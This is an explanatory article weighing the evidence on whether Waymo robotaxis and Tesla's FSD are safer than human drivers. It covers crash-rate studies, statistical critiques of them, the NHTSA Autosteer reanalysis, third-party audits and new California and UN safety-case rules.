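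The study found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven vehicles in the same areas. Compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the gap. Chance matters more for the injury figure, because Waymo had only two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected at the overall human rate. The 95% confidence interval for the 92% reduction is roughly 71% to 99%.

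Claims data do not depend on whether anyone called the police, and the people who file claims have no reason to favor Waymo. But the study was not independent of the company, since four of its six authors had also written the 7.1-million-mile paper as Waymo employees. Outsiders can't easily repeat the study because insurers hold the claims.

### The IIHS study

In July 2026 IIHS published a comparison that no Waymo employee had written. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 SGO records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, sometimes because a company and its contractor had both reported the same crash. Removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped incidents off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, two incidents with incomplete narratives, and events that weren't really crashes, such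 as a parking-gate arm hitting a car. These exclusions left 736 incidents.

The researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand. They counted every airbag deployment as reportable. They generally did not count crashes in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

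They judged 159 crashes, or 22%, to be police-reportable: 80 with confidence and 79 as "maybe". Waymo's cars had 89 of these, 64 of them in driverless operation. IIHS divided the 64 by Waymo's driverless mileage and compared the result with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
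|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The human total gives most weight to the cities where people drive most, while more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only slightly, to 67%.

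The Austin figure (4% higher in IIHS's press release, because of rounding) comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

The San Francisco result needs more explanation, because 25 crashes are enough to be informative. Waymo drove mostly within the city, but IIHS's benchmark also covers Oakland and other surrounding places. More than half of the recorded human crashes in the benchmark area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes around San Francisco are missing from the police data. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human benchmark.

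Waymo and IIHS still disagree widely about how often human drivers have injury crashes in San Francisco. Waymo estimates 6.71 per million miles and IIHS estimates 1.27, partly because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and concentrates on the streets its taxis use. Waymo's figure for its own taxis, 0.67, is 47% lower than even the IIHS estimate for humans.

### How much the IIHS result depends on judgement

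The overall finding depends heavily on which crashes were classed as police-reportable, a judgement that Teoh and colleagues call subjective. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. That comparison would be unfair, because the 372 include light bumps, while the human rate covers only crashes serious enough for the police to record.

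The researchers rejected 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents, and 139 of those rejections would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to match the human one. The SGO data suggest far fewer errors, since 16% of the rejected incidents across all companies include a mention of police involvement. If that share held for Waymo's driverless cars and every such incident were counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human one. Counting only the crashes the researchers were confident about would put it 88% below.

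The injury result depends less on the filter. Fourteen of the 64 crashes had a known injury, which gives a rate 81% below the human one. Another seven had injuries of unknown severity or none recorded, and including all seven would make the reduction 72%.

The data also cover too few miles to compare some types of crash. Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes and is compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to more than three times the human rate. Waymo's longer record is much better evidence on cyclists, with nine injury crashes where 65 were expected, but the company produced that record itself.

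IIHS was independent in important ways. Insurers fund it, and its researchers decided which crashes to count and took the human data from state and federal agencies. But they used Waymo's mileage by city and year, from the 56.7-million-mile paper, and relied on crash narratives that the companies had written, nearly all of which had redactions. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on RAVE, a checklist of good practice for such comparisons. The study was not a joint one, but its authors and Waymo's share some assumptions about method.

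IIHS could not calculate crash rates from the other 70 police-reportable crashes, 50 of them Cruise's, because it lacked adequate mileage data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculated rates using mileage that Waymo and Cruise had reported to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi services. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles in the CPUC's pilot programme, and Cruise's had 58.6. Cruise's rate rose to 63.9 after it moved from the pilot to full deployment. These results show that the method does not automatically favour driverless cars.

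### Whether Waymo's mileage can be trusted

All of Waymo's crash rates depend on the mileage that Waymo itself reports. The company's researchers took it from a Waymo website, and IIHS took it from their paper. An error in the mileage would push all the studies' results in the same direction, so their agreement is no evidence that the mileage is right. A commenter on The Argument's article complained that the figure comes from Waymo's "advertising blog posts".

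Only a very large error in the reported mileage would overturn the results. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 80%. Its injury rate would equal the human benchmark only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million. IIHS's overall result would hold unless the mileage was overstated at least threefold. A company with a smaller advantage would need closer checking, because overstating mileage by 25% would make a crash rate equal to that of humans look 20% lower.

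California's records allow a partial check of Waymo's figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from CPUC data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026. The CPUC also collects mileage, which outsiders can compare with the hub's figures for San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo drives 55% of its miles. Waymo supplies both sets of numbers, so a match would show only that it had told the regulator and the public the same thing, although lying to a regulator is riskier than exaggerating in an advertisement.

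Rear-end crashes provide a rough check that does not rely on Waymo's mileage. Drivers can do little to stop others from running into them, so researchers sometimes use such crashes as a stand-in for distance driven. According to IIHS, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If inflated mileage explained that whole gap, Waymo's cars would have driven about 30 million miles during the study instead of 50 million, and their overall crash rate would still be 47% below the human one. This calculation can't establish the true mileage, because it uses only 13 Waymo crashes and smoother braking may have prevented others, but it suggests that a threefold exaggeration is unlikely.

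Accurate mileage can still be too coarse for some uses. To match crashes in the federal data to miles over the same period, Jang had to interpolate between Waymo's cumulative totals, which gave an estimate of 116 million miles. IIHS recommends that every operator report mileage by month and location, and separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

### Zipper's critique and the replies

Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026, before the IIHS study appeared, that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, told Zipper that there was no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo pointed to its downloadable files. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI told The Argument that the files were missing nothing obvious needed for crash statistics. Lee agreed that results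 would be more credible from someone other than Waymo, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton". IIHS has since analysed 50 million miles, and its findings broadly agree with Waymo's.

Liu also wants controlled experiments that account for weather and road conditions, which crash records cannot replace. Waymo says it can't adjust its benchmark for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. Without mileage by hour, an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo drives more at night, when human crash rates are higher, or has more trouble in the dark.

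Liu also objects that Waymo drives mostly on slow streets. Waymo and IIHS partly address this by removing freeways from the human data. But in the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes (the human records often lack a speed limit). IIHS therefore compared Waymo with people who often drove on faster roads. The effect on the result is hard to predict, because crashes tend to be more severe on faster roads but more frequent on dense city streets. The Argument replies that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average, which would make Waymo's task harder.

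Koopman raised the problem that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, and about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. IIHS found that 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one. If all 64 crashes had led to injuries as often as those with passengers did, Waymo would have had about 29 injury crashes, still roughly 61% fewer than human drivers. Waymo and The Argument also point out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments are down by 82%.

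Liu suspected that robotaxi passengers might also skip their seat belts, which would make crashes deadlier. In the IIHS study, everyone wore a seat belt in 28 of the 33 occupied Waymos. That is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is small.

Cummings objects that a crash rate means little without information on the people who assist the cars remotely. The measured rate can still be accurate, because their help is part of the service that passengers use, but it does not show how the cars would perform with less help. If Waymo gave each remote worker more cars to assist, its past crashes would be a poorer guide to its future ones. The hub does not include data on how often the cars send requests for help.

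Some critics prefer to compare Waymo with professional drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, responds to a report that called Waymos more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers. A third of that report's statistical case was the San Francisco pileup in which a Waymo was waiting at a red light. Professional drivers are still a reasonable benchmark. Waymo says no public source gives their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* reports an overall rate of 15.5 crashes per million miles for Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's rate of 14.1 came from only 14 crashes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

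Zipper's remaining argument would hold even if every crash rate were accurate. Robotaxis may lead people to travel more by car or give up public transport. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20% safer per mile but increase total driving by 30% cause 4% more crashes, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Zipper told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that people should not ask only about safety per mile.

Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but its arithmetic is wrong. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. When its taxis replace a train journey or provide a trip nobody would otherwise have made, nearly every mile adds some risk.

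If half of Waymo's miles are empty, a rider who switches from their own car puts two Waymo miles on the road for each mile they travel. At Waymo's overall rate, the switch would still reduce injury crashes by 64%. By IIHS's figures for San Francisco, it would cut injury crashes by about half but increase police-reportable crashes of all kinds by about 30%.

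## The view that the company's own fleet analysis is the best evidence

A carmaker whose cars send it data can count crashes that no outsider would hear about. Teslas record how far they travel, on what type of road and whether FSD is on, and they register a hard impact even if nobody calls the police. Tesla therefore argues on its website that the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" is between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven manually, because both groups belong to one fleet and the same telemetry records both.

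One strength of this argument is that Tesla's sensors log crashes in the same way whether a person or the software is driving, while Waymo has to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. Tesla also has a large benchmark, about 25 billion miles of manual driving in the first ten months of 2025.

But the executives' figures come from a second comparison, between Teslas and the average American vehicle. The tenfold claim combined FSD with Autopilot, an older Tesla system meant for highways. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation, and its claim fell to seven times safer, which is still much more than the same-fleet comparison supports.

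### How Tesla calculates its figures

Tesla calls a crash "major" if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner. A "minor" crash sets off neither but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla says its five-second rule for attributing crashes to FSD allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take over.

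Tesla bases the national average on a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. It divides the miles driven by all American vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in such crashes. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the result as one major crash per 660,000 miles.

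These federal sources don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla estimates the difference from crashes of manually driven Teslas. If their crash rate on highways is 40% of their overall rate, Tesla assumes the same is true for all American drivers. It estimates the national rate of minor crashes in a similar way, from the ratio of minor to major crashes among manually driven Teslas.

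Only the overall figure contains any information about other American drivers. The average driver comes out about three times worse than a manual Tesla driver on highways, on other roads and in minor crashes because the method guarantees the same ratio in each case. Tesla defends using its own fleet's split by pointing out that it has more than three million vehicles across every state. A large fleet makes the split precise, but it doesn't show that owners of other cars divide their driving, or their crashes, in the same way.

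### The European dashboard

FSD does not comply with the European rules on driver assistance, so Tesla had to apply for exemptions. In support it published Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of eight studies with much of the underlying data. The most useful table covers major crashes in North America from January to October 2025:

| Type of road | FSD crashes | FSD miles (millions) | Manual crashes | Manual miles (millions) | Difference in rate |
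|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 2,430 | 11,409 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 1,153 | 2,511 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 6,275 | 8,258 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 49 | 82 | 2,810 | 2,812 | 40% lower |

(The manual figures are for Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Arterials carry through traffic, and collectors are the busier local streets.)

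Anyone can redo these calculations. FSD had 382 major crashes in 1.91 billion miles, a rate 61% below that of manual driving. But 63% of FSD's miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. Over the same number of miles on the same mix of roads, manual drivers would have had about 752 major crashes, so FSD had 49% fewer (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). If Tesla's best evidence is taken at face value, driving a Tesla with FSD is about twice as safe as driving one without it.

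The European studies in the dashboard are weaker evidence than they seem. Tesla's own test drivers covered about a million miles in Europe with FSD and had no crashes that Tesla attributes to the software. At the rates Tesla gives for its European customers driving manually, the test drivers would have had about one crash, major or minor, on those roads. So even if FSD were no safer than manual driving, there was a one-in-three chance of having none.

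Tesla also sent cars repeatedly around fixed routes in six European cities and reports a pass rate above 99% in more than 230,000 tests, such as crossing an intersection or obeying a traffic light. A test failed if the safety driver had to intervene. The tables list 2,267 failures over roughly 22,900 kilometres, or one every ten kilometres, though a single intervention may have counted as two failures. Tesla classes none of these failures as safety-critical, but they still show how much the safety of a supervised car can depend on its driver.

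Publishing the tables also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Tesla says in its summary that FSD had 77% to 97% fewer emergency-braking events than manual driving in Europe, but its table shows a reduction of only 70% on urban collector roads and a slightly higher rate with FSD on local roads.

Outsiders can't check the counts, because the dashboard doesn't list individual crashes. Tesla says it spent several months validating the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including checking whether each crash had been attributed to the right driving mode. That would be a significant check, but the dashboard gives only Tesla's account of it.

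In Europe, Tesla first reported that customers had 5.2 times fewer crashes with FSD than with manual driving, over 65 million kilometres in five countries, according to zecar. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives a later figure of 4.1 times fewer over 102 million kilometres, published before a committee vote on EU-wide approval scheduled for 6 October. At the earlier European rates for major and minor crashes together, manual drivers would have had about 74 crashes over 102 million kilometres, which implies about 18 with FSD. With so few crashes, the fall from 5.2 to 4.1 could easily be chance.

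### Airbag crashes and tow-away crashes

The largest known error is in the national average. Reuters found that Tesla was comparing its own airbag crashes with tow-away crashes nationwide, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters using only airbag crashes, and the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Benedetti said this still did not mean FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws.

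Tesla says it used the tow-away sample because it matches Tesla's own crashes better than two other federal databases, one dominated by minor property damage and the other limited to fatal crashes. That may be true, but the sample also records which crashes had airbags deployed, and Tesla could have used only those crashes.

The same-fleet comparison avoids this error because Tesla counts major crashes the same way in both groups. The error also seems to explain most of the difference between Tesla's two comparisons. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, quotes Tesla's highway figures of one major crash per 1.5 million miles for the average vehicle, 5 million for a manually driven Tesla with active safety features, and 8.9 million for a Tesla using FSD. The advertised 5.9-fold advantage therefore combines a 3.3-fold difference between the average vehicle and a manually driven Tesla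 with a 1.8-fold difference between that Tesla and one using FSD. A threefold error in the national average would account for nearly all of the 3.3-fold difference.

### New cars and old cars

Comparing Teslas with the much older American fleet also favours FSD, because newer cars of every make have features that prevent crashes. The size of this bias is uncertain. Among manually driven Teslas, those with active safety features have 57% fewer major crashes per mile than the older ones without them. Yet after Benedetti's correction, manually driven Teslas have airbag crashes about as often as the average American vehicle. This may be because older cars have fewer airbags to set off, or because the two counts still differ in some other way.

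The same-fleet comparison removes most, but not all, of this problem. Tesla's FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of its onboard computer. The manual figures appear to cover every Tesla with active safety features, since they include 25 billion miles over ten months, which matches the 30 billion a year that Tesla gives for its whole manually driven fleet. The FSD cars are therefore probably newer on average than the manually driven ones.

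One study in the dashboard uses better-matched cars. It compares lane changes in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD, and finds 99% fewer minor crashes per highway lane change when FSD was driving. But it covers only one manoeuvre and can't show how much of the overall difference comes from newer cars.

### Five seconds and thirty seconds

Tesla's five-second window leaves out some crashes that fall within the SGO's longer one. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes control eight seconds before the impact, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD.

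The same-fleet comparison makes this worse, because Tesla then counts the crash as a manual one. Correcting a few hundred misplaced crashes would hardly change the manual total of 12,668, but it would greatly increase FSD's total of 382. Moving 100 crashes from the manual total to FSD's would cut FSD's advantage from 49% to about 35%, and moving about 350 would eliminate it.

Nobody outside Tesla knows the real number. The 30-second window may not be the right one either, since a driver who has been in control for 25 seconds may crash for reasons unrelated to FSD. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing its counts for several windows, such as five, ten and 30 seconds.

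### Crashes that destroy the telemetry

Senators Markey and Blumenthal also pointed out in their June 2026 letter that a severe crash can disable the equipment that would have reported it. Tesla acknowledges that damage and poor mobile coverage can prevent it from recording some events. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.

When FSD is compared with the national average, every FSD crash missing from Tesla's data makes FSD look safer. Missing crashes don't distort the same-fleet comparison if Tesla misses the same share of manual and FSD crashes. If Tesla missed 10% of manual crashes and 20% of FSD crashes, the 49% reduction would really be 43%. Lost telemetry is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in airbag crashes.

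It could matter far more for deaths, which are rare and happen in the crashes most likely to destroy the equipment. Tesla publishes no separate figures for deaths or injuries, saying its sensors can't tell whether anyone was hurt. Koopman replies that Tesla could count lawsuits or use records from its insurance business, and that it already has to report deaths and injuries to NHTSA.

### When drivers choose to use FSD

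Even perfect crash counts would not solve the problem that drivers decide when to use FSD. They may turn it on for an easy journey and drive themselves through roadworks or heavy rain. Koopman also cites reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. Crashes that follow in such conditions count as manual.

Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and difficult miles are five times as dangerous as easy ones. If 90% of FSD miles are easy, but only half of manual miles are, FSD will have a crash rate 53% lower than manual driving. These numbers are invented, but they show that drivers' choices about when to use FSD could alone produce a difference as large as the one Tesla reports.

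Separating road types removes some of this bias. In the calculation above, it reduced FSD's advantage from 61% to 49%. Tesla admits in the dashboard that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation across its fleet. It describes the results as "observational associations", not as estimates of what FSD causes. On its public website, however, it calls the improvement in safety "clear and undeniable".

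The drivers may differ as well as the miles. Koopman suggests that owners who pay for FSD may be older and more careful, and may live in wealthier places with better roads. Some drivers' choices, such as turning FSD on when tired, would bias the result against it. Koopman also mentions anecdotal reports of drunk drivers relying on it.

Koopman concluded in November 2025 that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. If the dashboard's counts are right, people have a major crash about once every five million miles when they use FSD as they currently choose to. No one yet knows how often the same people would have crashed on the same journeys without FSD, so Koopman's conclusion still holds.

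An experiment could answer that question. Tesla could make FSD available in a random half of its new cars and compare all the driving in each half, whether FSD was on or off. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD would no longer distort the result, and Tesla would not need a five-second rule.

### Responses from Tesla and the regulators

Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters. NHTSA did not address the findings and referred questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

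The senators asked NHTSA to say by 6 July 2026 whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They also asked about the five-second window, the lost telemetry and Tesla's redactions. NHTSA does not appear to have published a reply.

Tesla has used its figures to persuade other regulators. Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, cites a Reuters review that found Tesla had presented its self-published figures to authorities in Sweden and the Netherlands. Researchers called those figures misleading.

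### The Autosteer study

NHTSA itself once produced a safety figure from Tesla's data. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when a Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that the rate of airbag crashes in Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers.

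NHTSA compared all miles driven before Autosteer was installed with all miles driven afterwards, whether or not the system was on. That design avoids the problem of drivers choosing when to use Autosteer. But it requires knowing each car's mileage at installation, and Tesla supplied the exact figure for only a minority of the cars.

Outsiders could not see this because NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Tesla later cited the figure in public statements, including one it made following another fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal. Quality Control Systems, a small data analysis company in Maryland, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017 and sued that June. NHTSA argued that releasing the data would harm Tesla's competitive position.

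According to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, the judge was unconvinced and said that NHTSA's investigator seemed to have done simple division. NHTSA released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) divides the 43,781 cars by what Tesla had recorded about their mileage at installation:

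| Mileage at installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| One reading before and a later one after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

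NHTSA's result comes from the bottom row. There were 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer (1.33 per million) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million), so the crash rate fell by 39%.

NHTSA's error appears in the other rows. If Tesla's last reading before installation was at 1,000 miles and its first reading afterwards was at 9,000, NHTSA counted the first 1,000 miles as "before" and everything beyond 9,000 as "after", and ignored the 8,000 in between. Across the 8,881 cars with such gaps, the ignored distance was 2.6 times the distance NHTSA counted as "before".

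NHTSA counted no miles before installation for the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, but it did count 15 airbag crashes those cars had in that period. Another three crashes before installation involved cars with no reading, which NHTSA treated as having had Autosteer from new. Counting these crashes without the miles driven in the same period made the crash rate before Autosteer look too high.

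Leaving out the cars with no recorded miles before installation shrinks the fall in the crash rate from 39% to 11%, and a fall that small could easily be chance. The 11% figure also doesn't account for gaps in the mileage records. Among the 8,881 cars with gaps, the crash rate fell 77% if all the missing miles came after installation and rose 61% if they all came before, so the data can't show whether it fell or rose in this group.

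A complete calculation is possible only for the 5,714 cars with exact figures. Their rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, an increase of 59%. This undermines NHTSA's claim, but it is not good evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. The rates are based on 32 crashes before installation and 64 afterwards, and a simple 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 4% increase to more than a doubling. These cars are also only 13% of the total, and nobody has explained why their records were complete when others were not.

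Another problem is that a car written off before Autosteer became available could never receive it, so its crash would be missing from the "before" count. That would make the earlier crash rate look too low and Autosteer look worse than it was. Of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before installation, 83 were still being driven after Autosteer was installed, a proportion that Quality Control Systems found remarkable.

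Other changes could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Tesla had activated features such as automatic emergency braking before it released Autosteer, so some of the "before" miles were driven without them. NHTSA could have checked for such effects by examining the same models without Autopilot over the same period, but it had asked Tesla only about cars that had Autopilot.

In Quality Control Systems' statistical model, cars that had driven further were, strangely, less likely to have had an airbag crash. This may be because crashed cars spend time off the road, but the mileage could also be wrong. The company said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

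Insurance records suggest a smaller effect than either headline figure. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, but with no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

In May 2018, before Quality Control Systems published its report, NHTSA called its own comparison "cursory" and said that it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, described the original figure as a rough calculation by an overworked agency that "took on greater significance than anyone intended". Tesla responded to the report by saying that the data covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by then. That was a reason to study newer data, but it did not answer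 the criticism that NHTSA had left out millions of miles.

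## The view that an outside auditor must see the evidence

Even a complete crash record may cover software that the company has since replaced, and it leaves out dangerous behaviour that happened not to hurt anyone. Waymo's failure to stop for school buses, for example, would have shown up in injury statistics only if a car had hit a child. Supporters of outside audits want an independent body to see internal records and examine how the developer finds and fixes such hazards and tests each update before release.

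Cruise's injury record gave little warning about pedestrians before October 2023, when one of its robotaxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. According to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, this was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1.7 pedestrian injury crashes over five million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had an 18% chance of having none. NHTSA opened an investigation two weeks after the crash and listed four incidents that raised doubts about Cruise's caution around pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

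An audit could also supply the starting confidence that Strigini and colleagues' method requires. Outsiders can't take that figure on the company's word, but they might accept it from an independent engineer who had studied the design records and test results.

### How a safety case works

The main document for such an engineer to examine is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its authors start with a broad claim, break it into narrower ones and support each with evidence. One small part of a driverless car's safety case might look like this (the example is invented):

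- Claim: after a collision, the car will not injure anyone further by moving.
- Argument: the car pulls over only if its sensors detect nobody in its path. Otherwise it stays still until a remote worker has checked the video.
- Evidence: the developer staged 300 collisions with dummies on a test track, and the car responded correctly every time.

The calculation used for miles without a death also shows, with 95% confidence, that a car with 300 passes and no failures fails in no more than 1% of collisions like those tested. An auditor would ask what those collisions were like. If every dummy landed in front of the car or beside it, the tests would not show how the car responds to a person trapped underneath, where its sensors work poorly. The car could detect a clear path and drive off with someone under it.

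The developer could fix this by adding a sensor, keeping the car still after any collision with a person, or changing the software and running new tests. Waiting for the problem to show up in the crash record would take a long time, because few crashes trap anyone, and someone would have to be hurt first.

However, the auditor has to think of the right question. An auditor who never considered that someone might be under the car would approve an argument that failed to address it. Even an auditor who finds no gaps has no crash rate to compare with that of human drivers.

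### What TÜV SÜD audited at Waymo

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited three of Waymo's programmes. Waymo (2024) announced a review of its work with police, firefighters and other emergency responders. Waymo (2025) announced audits of its safety case programme and of its remote assistance, in which the software asks a person for information about a confusing scene.

For the safety case audit, TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, choose evidence and manage the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. It confirmed that the programme follows guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and satisfies ISO 15026-2, an international standard. That standard covers the structure and contents of a safety case but not the quality of its evidence.

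These findings are about a process, and a company could follow it perfectly and still conclude that its cars were not ready for the road. Waymo's announcement does not say that TÜV SÜD compared the cars with human drivers or checked the mileage and crash counts behind the company's safety figures. So the audit gives outsiders reason to think Waymo's engineers work systematically and to be slightly more confident in the cars, but it can't confirm that the cars are "more than 10 times safer".

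The remote assistance audit included a site visit of several days and found that Waymo's practices matched another AVSC guideline. It partly answers Cummings's objection that crash rates mean little without information about the remote workers, since an outsider has now watched them work. But the announcement does not include figures showing how much the cars depend on these workers, such as how often a car sends a request for help.

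Waymo may also have helped to write the standards it met. Its head of safety best practices, Francesca Favarò, said in 2024 that the company had "spent years informing industry best practices". This is common in engineering, where companies employ most of the experts, but meeting guidance is less impressive when a company helped to write it.

An auditor could also check the published numbers. With access to Waymo's logs, it could compare the reported mileage with odometer readings and search the sensor data for impacts missing from the crash reports. At Tesla, it could count the crashes between five and 30 seconds after FSD switched off. These checks are much narrower than judging a whole safety case, and they would answer questions that outsiders have been unable to. Tesla says the Dutch vehicle authority ran checks of this kind on its data, though only Tesla has described them.

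### California's 2026 rule

California began to require safety cases under regulations approved on 28 April 2026. A company must prepare a structured safety case covering its vehicles' hardware, software and operations, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for self-driving cars. The company must also test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. Cars and other light vehicles must cover at least 50,000 miles in each phase.

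A 50,000-mile phase can show very little about crashes. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would average 0.2 police-reportable crashes over that distance, so it would have an 82% chance of finishing the phase without one. A fleet that crashed twice as often would still have a 67% chance. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence that a new system is ready.

The DMV will not see all of that evidence. The company submits a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, in which it must explain how the evidence supports the argument. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also prescribes no single safety standard, because it recognises that none covers the whole of automated driving. Instead, it asks each company to name the standards and methods it used.

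DMV staff review the description with the company's operating data, which will include new measures such as system failures in place of disengagements. They can also demand information about particular incidents on public roads. In the invented example, the company might truthfully write in its description that the car passed 300 staged collisions. The reviewer would notice the gap only if the company also described where the dummies landed or the reviewer thought to ask.

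The DMV's approach is understandable, because a complete safety case can be enormous and companies revise it throughout a system's life. But a regulator that reads a summary depends on the company to choose what goes into it. An independent auditor with access to everything would reduce that dependence.

### The UN regulation

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from an automated driving system's development to its retirement. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026).

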